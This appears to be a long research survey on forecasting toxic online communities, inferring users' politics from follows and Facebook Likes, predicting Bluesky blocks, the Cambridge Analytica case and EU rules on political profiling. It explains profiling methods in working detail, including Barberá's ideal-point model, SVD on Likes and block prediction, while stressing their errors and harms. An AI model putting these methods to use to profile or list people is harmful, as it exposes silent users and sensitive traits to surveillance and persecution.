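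Newer language models agree with human readers fairly well. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them with human labels on 766 Reddit posts about AI, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest kappa, at 0.72. It found 79 percent of the toxic posts, and 73 percent of the posts it flagged were toxic. GPT-5-mini found 98 percent of the toxic posts, but half of the posts it flagged were not toxic.

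Larger models may do better, but disagreement among human annotators limits how much better they can meaningfully do. On the half of the posts that came from forums devoted to the conflict over AI, the three annotators' agreement was only 0.69 on a similar scale before they discussed their differences. Zhang and colleagues did not test dialect or reclaimed words separately, so the older findings about who bears the errors may or may not apply to these models.

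They found that 30.0 percent of posts in the forums devoted to that conflict were toxic, against 4.4 percent in general forums about AI. A forecast that relies heavily on toxicity will therefore tend to flag communities where people argue about a contested issue, whichever side they take.

### What happens after a ban

Correctly flagging a community is useful only if acting on the flag reduces harm. Chandrasekharan and colleagues published the first large study of this question in 2017. They followed members of r/fatpeoplehate and r/CoonTown, two subreddits that Reddit banned in 2015, and found that those who stayed on the site posted less hate speech afterwards. In 2019, Habib and colleagues used the same design on more communities and found that members of banned or quarantined subreddits made offensive comments at about the same rate as before and stayed active in other hateful subreddits.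 The studies covered different bans, so both results may be correct.

Thomas, Riehm and colleagues (2021), in *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events*, examined eight bans and compared the members of each forum with similar users who had never posted there. Typically, 4 to 10 percent of active members left Reddit. In seven of the eight cases, members posted less than expected from the comparison group's activity. The exception was r/GunsForSale, perhaps because somebody opened r/GunAccessoriesForSale on the day of the ban. Thomas and colleagues did not examine what people wrote, so a fall in activity could mean fewer insults or just fewer harmless posts.

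Some of those who left went to Voat, a Reddit lookalike with hardly any moderation, which operated until December 2020. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) studied six of Voat's general-interest forums, on subjects such as games, pictures and technology, through four waves of Reddit bans. The forums' mean toxicity score rose from about 0.12 in late 2015 to about 0.25 in 2018 and stayed at that level. Over the whole period, Voat's jokes forum averaged 0.229, compared with 0.127 for Reddit's, while the two sites' technology forums hardly differed.

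Few newcomers became central figures in these forums. In most months, fewer than 5 percent had as many connections as the best-connected tenth of existing users. They seem to have changed the tone through their numbers, which would make it hard for a small site to protect itself by removing a few ringleaders. Tomašević and colleagues could not follow individuals from one site to the other, and they call their results descriptive. Voat's lax rules might have made it more toxic even without the newcomers. But a platform that counts only the abuse on its own pages will probably overestimate how much a ban achieves.

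All these studies examine bans imposed after the harm had occurred. None measured the effect of acting on a forecast, so the evidence on early action is indirect.

### Acting on a forecast

The case for early action is that harm can begin before a ban. By the time Reddit banned r/pizzagate, people were already threatening the restaurant's staff. A warning nine months ahead gives administrators time to try something milder than a ban, such as talking to the moderators or looking more closely at reported posts. Wrong flags also do less harm when the response is mild. At 8 percent precision there are more than 11 wrong flags for every right one, so acting on all of them is worthwhile only if it does more than 11 times as much good in a harmful community as it does damage in a harmless one. A quiet review might meet that condition, but a ban almost certainly wouldn't.

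Habib and colleagues accordingly recommend using their program only to direct human moderators' attention. *Predictively Combatting Toxicity in Health-related Online Discussions through Machine Learning* (2025) describes another mild measure. Its model estimates how toxic a user would be in a subreddit they have not yet joined, and the site could then avoid recommending that subreddit to them. The user could still join, but the site would have to keep a toxicity forecast for everyone, and people could not tell when theirs had changed what they see.

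The main objection to harsher measures is that they punish members for what their group might become. Most members have done nothing wrong at that point, and some would have left or objected if the forum had turned abusive. The best predictor makes this problem worse because it depends on where people used to post, so it counts critics, curious visitors and people who have changed their minds along with committed supporters. For example, a support forum for people leaving an extremist movement would probably have one of the highest scores on the site.

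Bans also raise this predictor for other forums. When Reddit closes a forum, its members move to others, which then have more users with a history in banned communities and so look more dangerous. Sometimes they are, since large groups of users have moved from one banned community to the next. Habib and colleagues conclude that Reddit might do better to intervene with the users of banned communities than with the communities themselves. That would spare bystanders in each new forum, but it requires a lasting record of which users belonged to which communities, which is user profiling. Ollagnier warns that early-warning systems can lead to disproportionate targeting and "surveillance-like practices".

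An early ban also removes the evidence that could have shown it to be a mistake, because nobody can observe what the forum would have become. If the ban is then added to the training data as a confirmed case, the next version of the program will predict bans of similar forums with more confidence. In the simulation, the bans were an independent check on the program because administrators had decided on them without it, but bans that follow the program's advice can't serve as that check.

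Forums sometimes change for the better. r/enoughsandersspam, one of the 118 forums that Habib and colleagues labelled hateful in 2019, began as a place to mock and harass supporters of the American politician Bernie Sanders. In late 2018 new moderators took it over and turned it into a forum for those supporters. An early ban would have spared people abuse, but keeping the old label after the takeover would have counted against the people the forum used to target.

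## Inferring politics and predicting blocks on Twitter and Bluesky

The Reddit forecasts relied mainly on where people had posted. On Twitter (now X) and Bluesky, a profiler can also use the list of accounts a person follows, even if that person never posts.

### Users and politicians on one scale

The best-known method comes from political science. Pablo Barberá, in *Birds of the Same Feather Tweet Together* (2015), assumed that people prefer to follow politicians whose views are close to their own. The model gives every user and every politician a position on a hidden left-right scale. The probability that user i follows politician j is

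P(i follows j) = logit⁻¹[ α_j + β_i − γ(θ_i − φ_j)² ]

Here θ_i is the user's position and φ_j is the politician's. The term α_j is the politician's popularity, which matters because Barack Obama attracts more followers than an obscure member of Congress whatever their views. β_i is the user's interest in politics, and γ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. The function logit⁻¹(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. If α_j + β_i is 0 and γ is 1, a user at the politician's position follows them with probability 0.50. The probability drops to 0.27 for a user one unit away and 0.02 for a user two units away.

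Only the follows are visible, so the program has to infer people's positions from them. It tries many positions and favours those that would make the actual follows and non-follows likely. This gives each person a range of plausible positions. To save time, Barberá first estimated the politicians' positions using 10,000 users who each followed at least ten political accounts, then estimated the other users' positions one by one.

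The analyst's choice of accounts to put in the politicians' place determines what the scale measures, because nothing in the formula is specific to politics. Barberá used legislators, parties and news media, and warned that using the whole Twitter network might produce a scale that doesn't measure ideology. If the analyst used clergy instead, the same program might sort people by religion.

The American estimates used 318 political accounts. For members of Congress, the estimated positions correlated with scores based on their votes at 0.94 in the House and 0.95 in the Senate. Much of that agreement comes from telling the parties apart. Within the parties, the correlation was 0.61 for Democrats and 0.55 for Republicans, so the method is much better at identifying which side someone is on than at identifying the radicals on that side.

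To check the model on ordinary users, Barberá matched accounts to public records by full name and zip code or county. Among 2,707 campaign donors, 98 percent of those on the left of the scale had given to Democrats and 90 percent of those on the right to Republicans. In Ohio, where the voter file is online, the model placed most registered Republicans to the right of most registered Democrats. These checks support the model, but they also show that anyone can link a Twitter account under a real name to a person's donations and party registration.

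The method did less well in some European countries. In Britain it put the Liberal Democrats in almost the same position as the Conservatives, perhaps because the two were governing in coalition. Who people follow reflects alliances and publicity as well as beliefs.

### Why ordinary users are harder

About 32.9 million accounts followed at least one of the 318 American political accounts, and Barberá kept 301,537 of them, or less than 1 percent. Many of the others were inactive, automated or abroad. But the filters also removed anyone who followed fewer than three political accounts, or who mentioned Obama or Romney in fewer than three tweets during the three months before the 2012 election. These filters make sense for estimating politicians' ideological positions, because well-informed followers are the best judges of them. However, it remains unclear how well the model places people who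 seldom talk about politics.

Cohen and Ruths (2013), in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, had already found that accuracy depends heavily on which users are tested. They compared politicians, people who stated a party or ideology in their profiles, and "modest" users, who discussed politics without declaring a side. To find modest users, who were scarce, they began with 10,000 ordinary American accounts, picked out up to ten political tweets from each, and paid people to guess the party. At least three of five readers agreed on a label for only about 3 percent of the accounts.

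| Users | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy of always guessing the more common party |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians (397) | 91% | 51% |
| Self-declared partisans (1,837) | 84% | 53% |
| Modest users (262) | 68% | 60% |

For modest users, then, the classifier was only eight percentage points more accurate than labeling everyone a Democrat. Classifiers also lost accuracy when Cohen and Ruths trained them on one group and tested them on another. The size of that loss is unclear, because the paper's text gives a politician-trained classifier 11 percent accuracy on modest users, but no figure in its table is below 54 percent. The table is more believable, since reversing the answers of a classifier with 11 percent accuracy would make it 89 percent accurate.

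This isn't a direct test of Barberá's model, because the classifier relied mainly on words and hashtags. Cohen and Ruths suggested that following behaviour might work better for people who say little. But campaign donors resemble self-declared partisans more than they resemble modest users, so a profiler probably wouldn't reach 90 percent accuracy on everybody.

Estimates also go out of date. Shen, Bail and Volfovsky (2026), in *Enhancing joint ideal point estimation strategies with Twitter social networks*, followed politicians and ordinary users from 2017 to 2022 and found that standard methods can give inconsistent positions over time. A politician who becomes famous gains followers from all sides, and so may seem to move towards the centre without changing their opinions. Shen and colleagues make the estimates more stable by adding the words in people's tweets, but this doesn't help with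 people who don't tweet.

### A silent user with five follows

Suppose a user has never posted and follows five political accounts. Four of these follows point to side A and one to side B, and each follow points to the user's true side with probability 0.7. Before looking at the follows, an analyst considers both sides equally likely.

Each A follow is 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, times as likely if the user is on side A as if the user is on side B. It therefore multiplies the odds of A by 2.33, and the B follow divides them by the same number. One A follow and the B follow cancel out, which leaves three:

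odds of A = (0.7/0.3)³ ≈ 12.7, so P(A) = 12.7/13.7 ≈ 93%

Five weak hints together produce a confident answer about someone who disclosed nothing. The multiplication is valid only if the follows are independent once the user's side is known, which Barberá's model also assumes. Real follows are often related. A user may follow one account and then accept three similar ones that the site recommends, or follow four colleagues from the same office.

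Bluesky lets anyone compile a starter pack, a list of accounts that a newcomer can follow all at once. Adleyba and Varol (2026), in *Who Belongs Together?*, studied 2,718 packs with a median of 59 members, and they cite an earlier finding that packs produced up to 43 percent of daily follows at their peak. If our silent user got the four A accounts from one pack, all four follows came from a single click.

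The probability that a user leans left or right also depends on how common each leaning is on the platform. Nogara and colleagues classified 74.6 percent of active Bluesky users as left-leaning and 7.2 percent as right-leaning, based on the news sites those users linked to. A user with four follows that suggest right-leaning politics and one that suggests left-leaning politics is much less likely to lean right on such a platform than in an evenly divided population.

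| Assumption | Odds of A | Chance of A |
|---|---|---|
| Independent follows, sides equally common | 12.7 | 93% |
| The four A follows are worth only two independent ones | 2.33 | 70% |
| The four A follows are worth only one | 1 | 50% |
| Independent follows, but A is the right and the user is on Bluesky (centrists left out) | 1.23 | 55% |

A program that doesn't account for these problems will report 93 percent in every row. An advertiser can tolerate such errors, but they are much more serious if the output is a list of suspected opponents, because the silent user has posted nothing that could correct the mistake.

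### People who disclose little or have no account

Someone who follows nobody may still be visible in other people's data. Researchers have inferred personal traits from people's own Facebook Likes, but a platform could compile a record of a non-user, known as a shadow profile, from what its members share.

In *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, Garcia (2017) tried to predict the relationship status and sexual orientation of people outside a social network from their contacts inside it. The data came from Friendster, a defunct network, according to Scientific American. Both traits follow regular patterns among friends. Straight women, for example, were more likely to be friends with men, according to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*.

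Garcia then measured how the predictions changed over the network's history. They improved as the network grew and as more members disclosed their contact lists, and the two effects multiplied each other. A platform can get such lists through a phone app that asks for access to the address book, for example. A person who grants access gives away information about everyone in the book, most of whom have no say. Garcia's result shows that a platform could build shadow profiles, but Garcia noted that it doesn't show that any platform does so.

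Bagrow, Liu and Mitchell (2017), in *Information flow reveals prediction limits in online social activity*, reached a more dramatic conclusion: that a person's contacts alone provide 95 percent of the predictive accuracy that anyone could achieve. The figure needs some unpacking. They took 927 Twitter users and the 15 accounts that each mentioned most, about 31 million posts in all. From the order of the words they calculated an upper limit on how often a perfect program could guess a user's next word:

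| Text available to the program | Limit on correct guesses |
|---|---|
| The user's own past tweets | about 53% |
| Tweets of the user's contacts, extrapolated to many contacts | 60.8% |
| Both together, extrapolated | 64.0% |
| Tweets of unrelated users, extrapolated | 51.2% |

The 95 percent figure is 60.8 divided by 64.0. Eight or nine contacts were enough to match what the user's own tweets provide. But unrelated users reach 51.2, which is 80 percent of 64.0, so real contacts add about ten points. Much of what makes a person's next word predictable is ordinary English and the day's news, which are not specific to that person.

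Those ten points are what matters for privacy, because the contacts would still be there if the user deleted the account. Bagrow and colleagues conclude that someone could in principle profile a person who avoids the platform completely. However, they studied words rather than politics, and they estimated the limit for a perfect program, so an actual one may be less accurate.

Profilers can also use information from people who have no tie to a user. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, describes a study of nearly 6,000 Twitter users in which Chen and colleagues compared each user's social ties with people who shared the user's surroundings but had no tie to the user. Ties were more informative overall, but several unconnected people together could sometimes predict more than a few friends could. A profiler would therefore still have some information about a user who cut every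 tie.

### Toxicity and politics in the same dataset

Several studies have estimated the political leanings and toxicity of the same accounts, though none was designed to rank political groups for punishment.

Hanley and Durumeric (2023), in *Twits, Toxic Tweets, and Tribal Tendencies*, collected 89.6 million tweets from 43,151 users in the United States. They estimated users' politics from the accounts they followed, using correspondence analysis, a faster relative of Barberá's model. The method starts with a table of users and political accounts, marking each follow with a 1, and finds the direction along which the users' choices differ most. The analyst can then add other accounts that left-leaning or right-leaning users tend to follow, which makes it possible to place people who follow no politicians. To measure toxicity, Hanley and Durumeric trained their own language model, which outperformed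 Perspective on a standard test.

They found that a user's position on the political spectrum had little bearing on how toxic their tweets were. The best predictor was the toxicity of the accounts they interacted with. Users who engaged with a wider range of political views also tended to be more toxic, so a filter that removed the most toxic accounts might remove many of the people who argue across party lines.

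To get these results, though, Hanley and Durumeric needed a political score and a toxicity score for every account. Someone drawing up a list of opponents could sort the accounts by politics and use the toxicity scores to make the list look like moderation.

The Bluesky study by Nogara and colleagues did something similar for whole communities, but its comparison of their toxicity is flawed. The English-speaking political community scored as the most toxic of the five. Its German-speaking counterpart, which also leaned left, had a median of zero toxic posts, as did the largest community, which was Japanese-speaking. Detoxify, the software that scored the posts, covers seven languages, but neither German nor Japanese is among them, a restriction Nogara and colleagues acknowledge. The zeros probably reflect the software's limits more than the users' behavior, and an automatic system that targeted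 the "most toxic" community would be choosing partly by language.

For *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021) collected 1.18 million conversations around five news outlets and 1,430 candidates in the 2018 US midterms, and downloaded participants' lists of friends and followers every day. Toxic replies came more often from people with no social connection to the person they were answering. A model used the shape of a conversation and a user's ties to the other participants to predict whether that user's next reply would be toxic. Its accuracy was 68 percent for the news outlets and 70.5 percent for the candidates.

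Roughly three in ten of these predictions are wrong. They might be good enough for prompting someone to reread a reply before posting it, but they would be a poor basis for suspending anyone. Removing a few offenders wouldn't solve the problem either, because Saveski and colleagues found toxic tweets spread across many users who were only mildly or moderately toxic.

### The Good Game Auto Blocker

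In November 2014, software engineer Randi Harper released the Good Game Auto Blocker, a tool that applied guilt by association on Twitter. Women who worked in or wrote about video games were facing a harassment campaign called Gamergate, and blocking hundreds of accounts by hand was impractical. The program compared the follower lists of a handful of accounts prominent in Gamergate and flagged anyone who followed more than one of them. People who subscribed to the resulting blocklist automatically blocked the accounts on it.

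The rule is a crude version of the inference about the silent user. It treats two follows as enough evidence and ignores everything else, including whether the person has ever harassed anyone. Reporters, researchers and worried targets of the campaign all had reasons to follow its leaders. The International Game Developers Association recommended the list on its website as a resource against harassment, then withdrew the recommendation after it emerged that the chair of its Puerto Rico chapter was on it.

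In Harper's defence, the tool was voluntary and its users needed relief quickly. Nobody has a right to another person's attention, and a wrongly flagged account could still post and talk to everyone who didn't subscribe. For someone receiving hundreds of abusive messages, not hearing from a few harmless strangers matters little. Flagged people could also ask for removal.

The list did more harm when others used it for a different purpose, even though the program was no less accurate than before. Many errors are tolerable in a private filter, but a professional body's endorsement turned the list into something like a register of harassers, in an industry where reputation affects who gets hired. Harper's rule also needed only public follower lists, so the same few lines of code would work for any cause whose leaders have accounts.

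### Predicting who will block whom

*Who's Blocking Whom?* (Galbiati, Bono and colleagues, 2027), released in September 2026 ahead of formal publication, examined whether a program can predict individual blocks on Bluesky. Most platforms keep blocks private, but Bluesky makes them public. The data cover June to August 2024 and contain 3.07 million blocks by 219,487 users against 594,131 targets, along with 263 million follows, likes, reposts and replies.

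With 2.56 million users, there are about 6.6 trillion ordered pairs of a possible blocker and a possible target. That is far too many to score, so the program needs a rule for choosing candidates, and even a good model can't predict a block if the rule leaves out the target. The obvious rule, considering only pairs who have interacted in the past seven days, misses almost all blocks because only 5.2 percent followed such contact. In most of the blocks that did, the future target had approached the future blocker and received no response.

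The other 94.8 percent of blocks involved no recent contact between the two accounts. People can block someone after reading a post, and reading leaves no public trace. Galbiati and colleagues therefore added pairs of accounts that had both interacted with the same third account. Very popular accounts link almost everyone to everyone, so the researchers did not count the best-connected 1 percent as third accounts.

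For each candidate, the program computed features from the previous week: how the two users had interacted, how active and visible each was, how many blocks each had made and received, what they posted, and how they were connected. LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, then scored the pairs. In a first comparison it reached an AUC of 0.932, slightly better than a graph neural network's 0.919, and took about an eighth of the time to train. In the main test, the program had to pick the true target from six candidates, where guessing would succeed 16.7 percent of the time:

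| Candidates | Share of all blocks covered | True target ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Recent direct contact | 5.2% | 72.4% |
| The same, with five wrong candidates chosen to resemble the target | 5.2% | 65.7% |
| Direct contact or a shared contact | 22.0% | 61.3% |

Multiplying the two percentages in a row gives the share of all blocks for which the program would pick the right target. Under the broadest rule, that share is about 0.22 × 0.613, or 13 percent, and only if someone has already narrowed the choice to six candidates. A real user would have far more than six. The study does not support the idea that a platform can foresee most of its users' conflicts from a week of public activity.

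The strongest single predictor was the number of blocks the target had recently received from other people. Used alone, it achieved an AUC between 0.72 and 0.81. Galbiati and colleagues caution that they can't tell why it works. An account may collect blocks because it harasses people, because it is famous or controversial, or because a group has organised against it.

*Adverse Online Social Interactions* (Cheng, Ge and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for more than one of these explanations. On X and Bluesky, pairs of users with a block or an unfollow between them had more toxic exchanges than pairs on friendly terms, so a block is some evidence of hostility. But on Bluesky, after one user blocks an account, a follower of that user sometimes blocks it within a week, and in some cases a follower of the follower does too. This pattern doesn't prove imitation, since all three may have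 seen the same offensive post. If some of it is imitation, a high block count partly measures how well connected the first blocker was.

A tool that suggested accounts to block on this basis would strengthen the effect, because each accepted suggestion would add to the target's block count and make further suggestions more likely. Harper's program selected accounts by whom they followed, whereas this tool would select them largely by whether other users had already blocked them. An unpopular minority could disappear from view without any moderator ruling against it.

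Galbiati and colleagues discuss this danger more fully than most researchers who publish prediction studies. They say their aim is to understand blocking, not to offer a product. They argue that any tool built on such predictions should be opt-in, leave the decision to the user, and not treat earlier blocks as proof of bad conduct. They cite research which found that shared blocklists can protect people from harassment but can also produce false positives and a sense of injustice. They did not release the raw records of blocks and interactions because those reveal sensitive relationships between identifiable people. They also acknowledge that block prediction could be misused to evade blocks or harass others.

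Withholding the dataset protects people less than it would on another platform, because the original records remain public. However, a hostile party would have to assemble those records itself.

### What open records allow

Bluesky broadcasts its users' activity in a public stream called the Firehose, which anyone can read without an account. This openness benefits users, who can share blocklists, build their own moderation tools and check whether the platform enforces its rules evenly. On a closed platform, they have to trust the company for most of this.

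Researchers also depend on access to platform data. Hanley and Durumeric's data end in 2022 because Twitter restricted access after Elon Musk bought the company. In April 2026, Adleyba and Varol collected about 103 million follow connections around the members of their Bluesky starter packs, along with 166 million posts, and ran two programs that guess demographic traits. They wanted to know whether curators choose people like themselves, a reasonable question about who gets noticed on a new platform.

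Anyone else can collect the same material. In some cases, starter packs make community detection unnecessary because someone has already assembled and named the group. Adleyba and Varol sorted the packs into 17 subjects, including politics and journalism, medicine, and LGBTQ+ topics. A pack that helps newcomers find a community also gives a hostile government or a harasser a list of its visible members. The members did not compile the list, and some may be on it only because the curator likes their posts.

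A public block may reveal fear, rather than the interest that a follow shows. Someone who blocks a former partner or a stalker leaves a record that the blocked person can find. A harasser could infer that people who have blocked the same account are on the same side of a dispute, or use the absence of a block to identify people they can still reach.

Closing the records would keep most outsiders from using them, including researchers who might expose abuses, but the company would still have everything. It could run Barberá's model on every user, and a government could demand the results. Bluesky could also make blocks private and leave follows open, which would protect the people with the most to fear from a public block. This would not protect the silent user, whose five follows would remain visible. That user could make their politics harder to infer by following a few accounts from the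 other side, but would then have those accounts' posts in their feed.

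## Facebook Likes, Cambridge Analytica and the European rules on political profiling

A user who follows no politicians may still reveal their politics by liking bands, films and snacks. In 2013 psychologists showed that a computer could infer a lot about people from their Facebook Likes, which were then public by default. A year later Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, set out to profile American voters in the same way. The European Union has since restricted political profiling, though its rules are somewhat hard to apply to groups found by an algorithm.

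### From Likes to traits

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, studied 58,466 Americans who had volunteered their data through myPersonality, a Facebook app. They built a table with a row for each user and a column for each of 55,814 Likes, entering a 1 where the user had that Like and a 0 elsewhere. The table is also a graph with two kinds of node, users and pages, and each edge joins a user to a page they liked. It had about 10 million edges, so 99.7 percent of the table's cells held a 0.

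A model with 55,814 separate weights would mostly learn accidents. Kosinski and colleagues therefore compressed the table M with a singular-value decomposition:

M ≈ U Σ Vᵀ

Each column of V is a pattern of Likes that tend to occur together, Σ gives the strength of each pattern, and each row of U records how closely one user fits each pattern. The researchers kept the 100 strongest patterns, so each user was described by 100 numbers. A pattern is a little like a community that people can belong to to different degrees. Two users who share no Likes can still get similar numbers if they like things that appeal to the same crowd.

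For yes-or-no traits, a logistic regression then turned a user's numbers C₁ to C₁₀₀ into a probability:

P(trait) = logit⁻¹(α + β₁C₁ + … + β₁₀₀C₁₀₀)

In each of ten rounds, the program chose the weights β using data from nine tenths of the users and predicted the trait for the remaining tenth, so that it tested its predictions only on users whose data had not set the weights. It used only 30 patterns for sexual orientation, drug use and parents' separation because fewer users had supplied this information.

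| Distinction | AUC |
|---|---|
| African American or white | 0.95 |
| Man or woman | 0.93 |
| Gay or straight man | 0.88 |
| Democrat or Republican | 0.85 |
| Christian or Muslim | 0.82 |
| Lesbian or straight woman | 0.75 |
| Parents together or separated before the user was 21 | 0.60 |

Personality was harder to predict. The correlation between predicted and measured scores was 0.43 for openness to experience, 0.40 for extraversion, and lower for the other three traits. Later results were similar. A meta-analysis cited in *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* put the correlations between 0.29 and 0.40. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16 percent of the variation between people.

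Most of the Likes that helped predict a trait had no obvious connection with it. Fewer than 5 percent of the users labelled gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the model relied on weaker hints from more popular pages, such as Britney Spears's. Liking curly fries was among the best predictors of high intelligence. Avoiding Likes that obviously reveal a trait therefore gives users little protection.

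### What an AUC of 0.85 means

Kosinski and colleagues wrote that their model distinguished Democrats from Republicans "in 85% of cases". This is easy to misread because each case is a pair of one Democrat and one Republican, and the model ranks the two correctly in 85 percent of pairs. A campaign has to judge one person at a time, so it must choose a cut-off score.

Accuracy for individuals depends on how the scores are distributed. If each party's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUC of 0.85 means their averages are 1.47 standard deviations apart. If the parties are also equally common, the best cut-off classifies about 77 percent of people correctly. That is accurate enough to save money on mailings, but nearly one voter in four is misclassified.

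Rare traits fare much worse. In the study, 4.3 percent of the men whose orientation was known counted as gay. With the same bell-curve assumption and the AUC of 0.88, a list drawn from 10,000 such men would look like this:

| Cut-off | Gay men listed (of 430) | Straight men listed (of 9,570) | Share of the list that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates for both groups | 343 | 1,944 | 15% |
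| Only 1% of straight men listed | 109 | 96 | 53% |

The stricter list misses three quarters of the gay men, and almost half the men on it are not gay. Where people persecute gay men, a man listed by mistake is in danger too. Kosinski and colleagues warned that even incorrect predictions could threaten a person's "well-being, freedom, or even life".

The sample may well also overstate the model's accuracy. Political views were available for 9,752 users, a sixth of the total, because the others had not stated a usable one on their profiles. Cohen and Ruths found that Twitter users who declare a side are much easier to classify than those who don't, and the same may well be true on Facebook. Nobody could check the predictions for the users whose privacy is at stake, those who kept their politics to themselves.

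Kosinski and colleagues also listed benefits, including better product recommendations and cheaper psychological research. One of their examples was an insurance advertisement that stresses security when shown to emotionally unstable users and threats when shown to stable ones. Cambridge Analytica would soon offer political campaigns much the same tailoring of messages to personality.

### How one user's consent exposed hundreds of friends

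The main American account of the case comes from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. According to its *Complaint* (2019), Cambridge Analytica and its British affiliate SCL Elections learned of the Cambridge research on Likes in late 2013 or early 2014. They went into business with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the same university who had not co-written the 2013 paper. Kogan had an older Facebook app of a kind that newcomers could no longer get.

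Facebook let such an app collect data on a user and on all of that user's friends, unless the friends had switched this off in their settings. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would end access to friends' data, but gave existing apps another year. Kogan's company, Global Science Research (GSR), signed a contract with SCL that June. Facebook had by then received Kogan's request for access beyond the deadline. It refused the request but did not cut the app off early.

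The project then went through four steps:

1. A survey firm recruited Americans during the summer of 2014 and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions and connect their Facebook accounts.
2. The app took each user's Likes, birthdate, gender, city and list of friends, along with the friends' names, birthdates, genders, cities and Likes.
3. Kogan trained a model on the people who had both answered the questions and supplied Likes, then applied it to the friends, who had supplied only Likes without knowing it. The model generally needed at least ten Likes for a confident score.
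4. GSR and SCL matched the results to voter records by name, date of birth and location.

Half of the participants at first refused to connect their accounts. The app then included a promise not to download their names "or any other identifiable information", but it collected their Facebook user IDs, which link directly to their profiles. The FTC's main charge concerned this false promise.

Between 250,000 and 270,000 Americans used the app, which reached 50 to 65 million of their friends, or roughly 185 to 260 per user. At least 30 million were identifiable Americans. Cambridge Analytica and SCL paid a little over $500,000 in total, or about two cents per identifiable American. Facebook's own estimate is up to 87 million people worldwide.

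Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt by 2019 and never answered the FTC's complaint. In *Opinion of the Commission*, Commissioner Noah Phillips therefore took the alleged facts as undisputed and found the company liable. Evidence that British investigators gathered from seized computers matches the FTC's account of how the data collection worked.

### What the models did and what nobody could establish

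The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, searched 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data. In its closing letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) reported that the company added GSR's material to a much larger collection of purchased voter files and consumer data. A typical combined record held a person's name, address and voter number, along with scores for likely party, voting frequency and personality. Other models used Likes for pages such as "the Bible" or "National Rifle Association" to predict partisanship. The company then looked for clusters of people with similar scores to find possible audiences for advertisements.

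In the methods that the ICO describes, the company formed these clusters from predicted scores rather than from who knew whom, so they were not communities in a friendship graph. The company did hold a graph database of 30 million people from Facebook. Friendships had mattered earlier, when the app used them to collect data on people who had never heard of it.

Cambridge Analytica's staff worked as most data analysts would, downloading free, widely used software and trying different models until one predicted well. The ICO thought the models were probably much less accurate for new people than for those whose data had trained them, and in internal messages staff doubted what their bosses told clients. The company's marketing claim to have "over 5,000 data points" on 230 million Americans also appeared to be exaggerated.

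The evidence gets thinner at each step from collecting the data to influencing an election:

| Claim | What the official record supports |
|---|---|
| The app took friends' data and misled its users | Established by the FTC and consistent with the ICO's evidence |
| The company scored about 30 million American voters | Established |
| Political advertisements drew on the profiling | The ICO accepts this in general and suspects it for the 2016 presidential campaign |
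| A particular advertisement used particular GSR data | The ICO could not determine this |
| GSR's data helped to decide the Brexit referendum | The ICO found that the data could not have been used, since it covered American voters |
| The profiling changed votes | Neither regulator measured this |

People most often overstate what the third row shows. SCL worked with AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that placed Facebook advertisements for its clients, and the ICO understood that the profiling had informed the choice of audience. This shows an attempt to persuade people, but finding out whether tailored messages persuade better than ordinary ones requires experiments rather than evidence from seized servers.

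Byline Times, in *Outside the system* (2020), complained that newspapers had reported the British letter as clearing the Leave campaigns, although it was a limited reply to a parliamentary committee's questions. The complaint is fair, since the letter also records fines against two of those campaigns. But the complaint doesn't address the specific reason the ICO gave for its finding on GSR's data.

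Some of the evidence may never be recovered, because several senior figures refused interviews with the ICO and some of the seized devices were encrypted or damaged. The US Senate Intelligence Committee reported that it could not obtain the company's communications because the British authorities had seized them. When an MP raised this in the UK Parliament, Information Commissioner Elizabeth Denham replied that the committee had never asked her office for them.

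Facebook paid £500,000 to the ICO and $5 billion in a related FTC case about misleading users over their privacy. Alexander Nix, who ran Cambridge Analytica, received a seven-year ban from acting as a company director. The FTC's settlements with Nix and Kogan required both to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from it. Destroying the algorithms matters because a trained model keeps much of the data's value after the data are gone. Enforcement was still difficult. Nix had certified in 2017 that the data were gone, but the FTC alleged two years later that others still held them or models based on them. Facebook's decision to close off access to friends' data probably did more to prevent a repeat than any of the penalties.

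### The European rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 9 gives special protection to data revealing political opinions, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and a few other traits. Organisations may process such data only under an exception, such as when the person has given explicit consent or has plainly made the data public.

In 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-184/20 that Article 9 gives data which indirectly reveal a sensitive trait the same protection as data which state it. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests online and to name their spouse or partner. The partner's name can reveal the official's sexual orientation, even though a name isn't sensitive in itself.

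By that reasoning, a list of the political accounts someone follows is sensitive data. The limit of the protection is less clear, because the ruling sets no minimum probability for the deduction. A partner's name makes the deduction nearly certain, while a Like for curly fries shifts the odds slightly. If any statistical hint were enough, almost every record about a person would be sensitive.

Three later laws add to the GDPR:

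| Rule | Who must follow it | What it restricts | Does consent lift the restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Anyone processing personal data under the GDPR | Processing data that reveal sensitive traits | Yes, if explicit |
| Digital Services Act, Article 26(3) | Online platforms, except small ones | Showing advertisements based on profiling with sensitive data | No |
| Regulation 2024/900, Article 18 | Anyone who uses personal data to target online political advertising | Targeting and automated delivery | Consent is required, but doesn't permit profiling with sensitive data |
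| AI Act, Article 5 | Providers and users of AI systems | Among other things, deducing a person's politics from biometric data | No |

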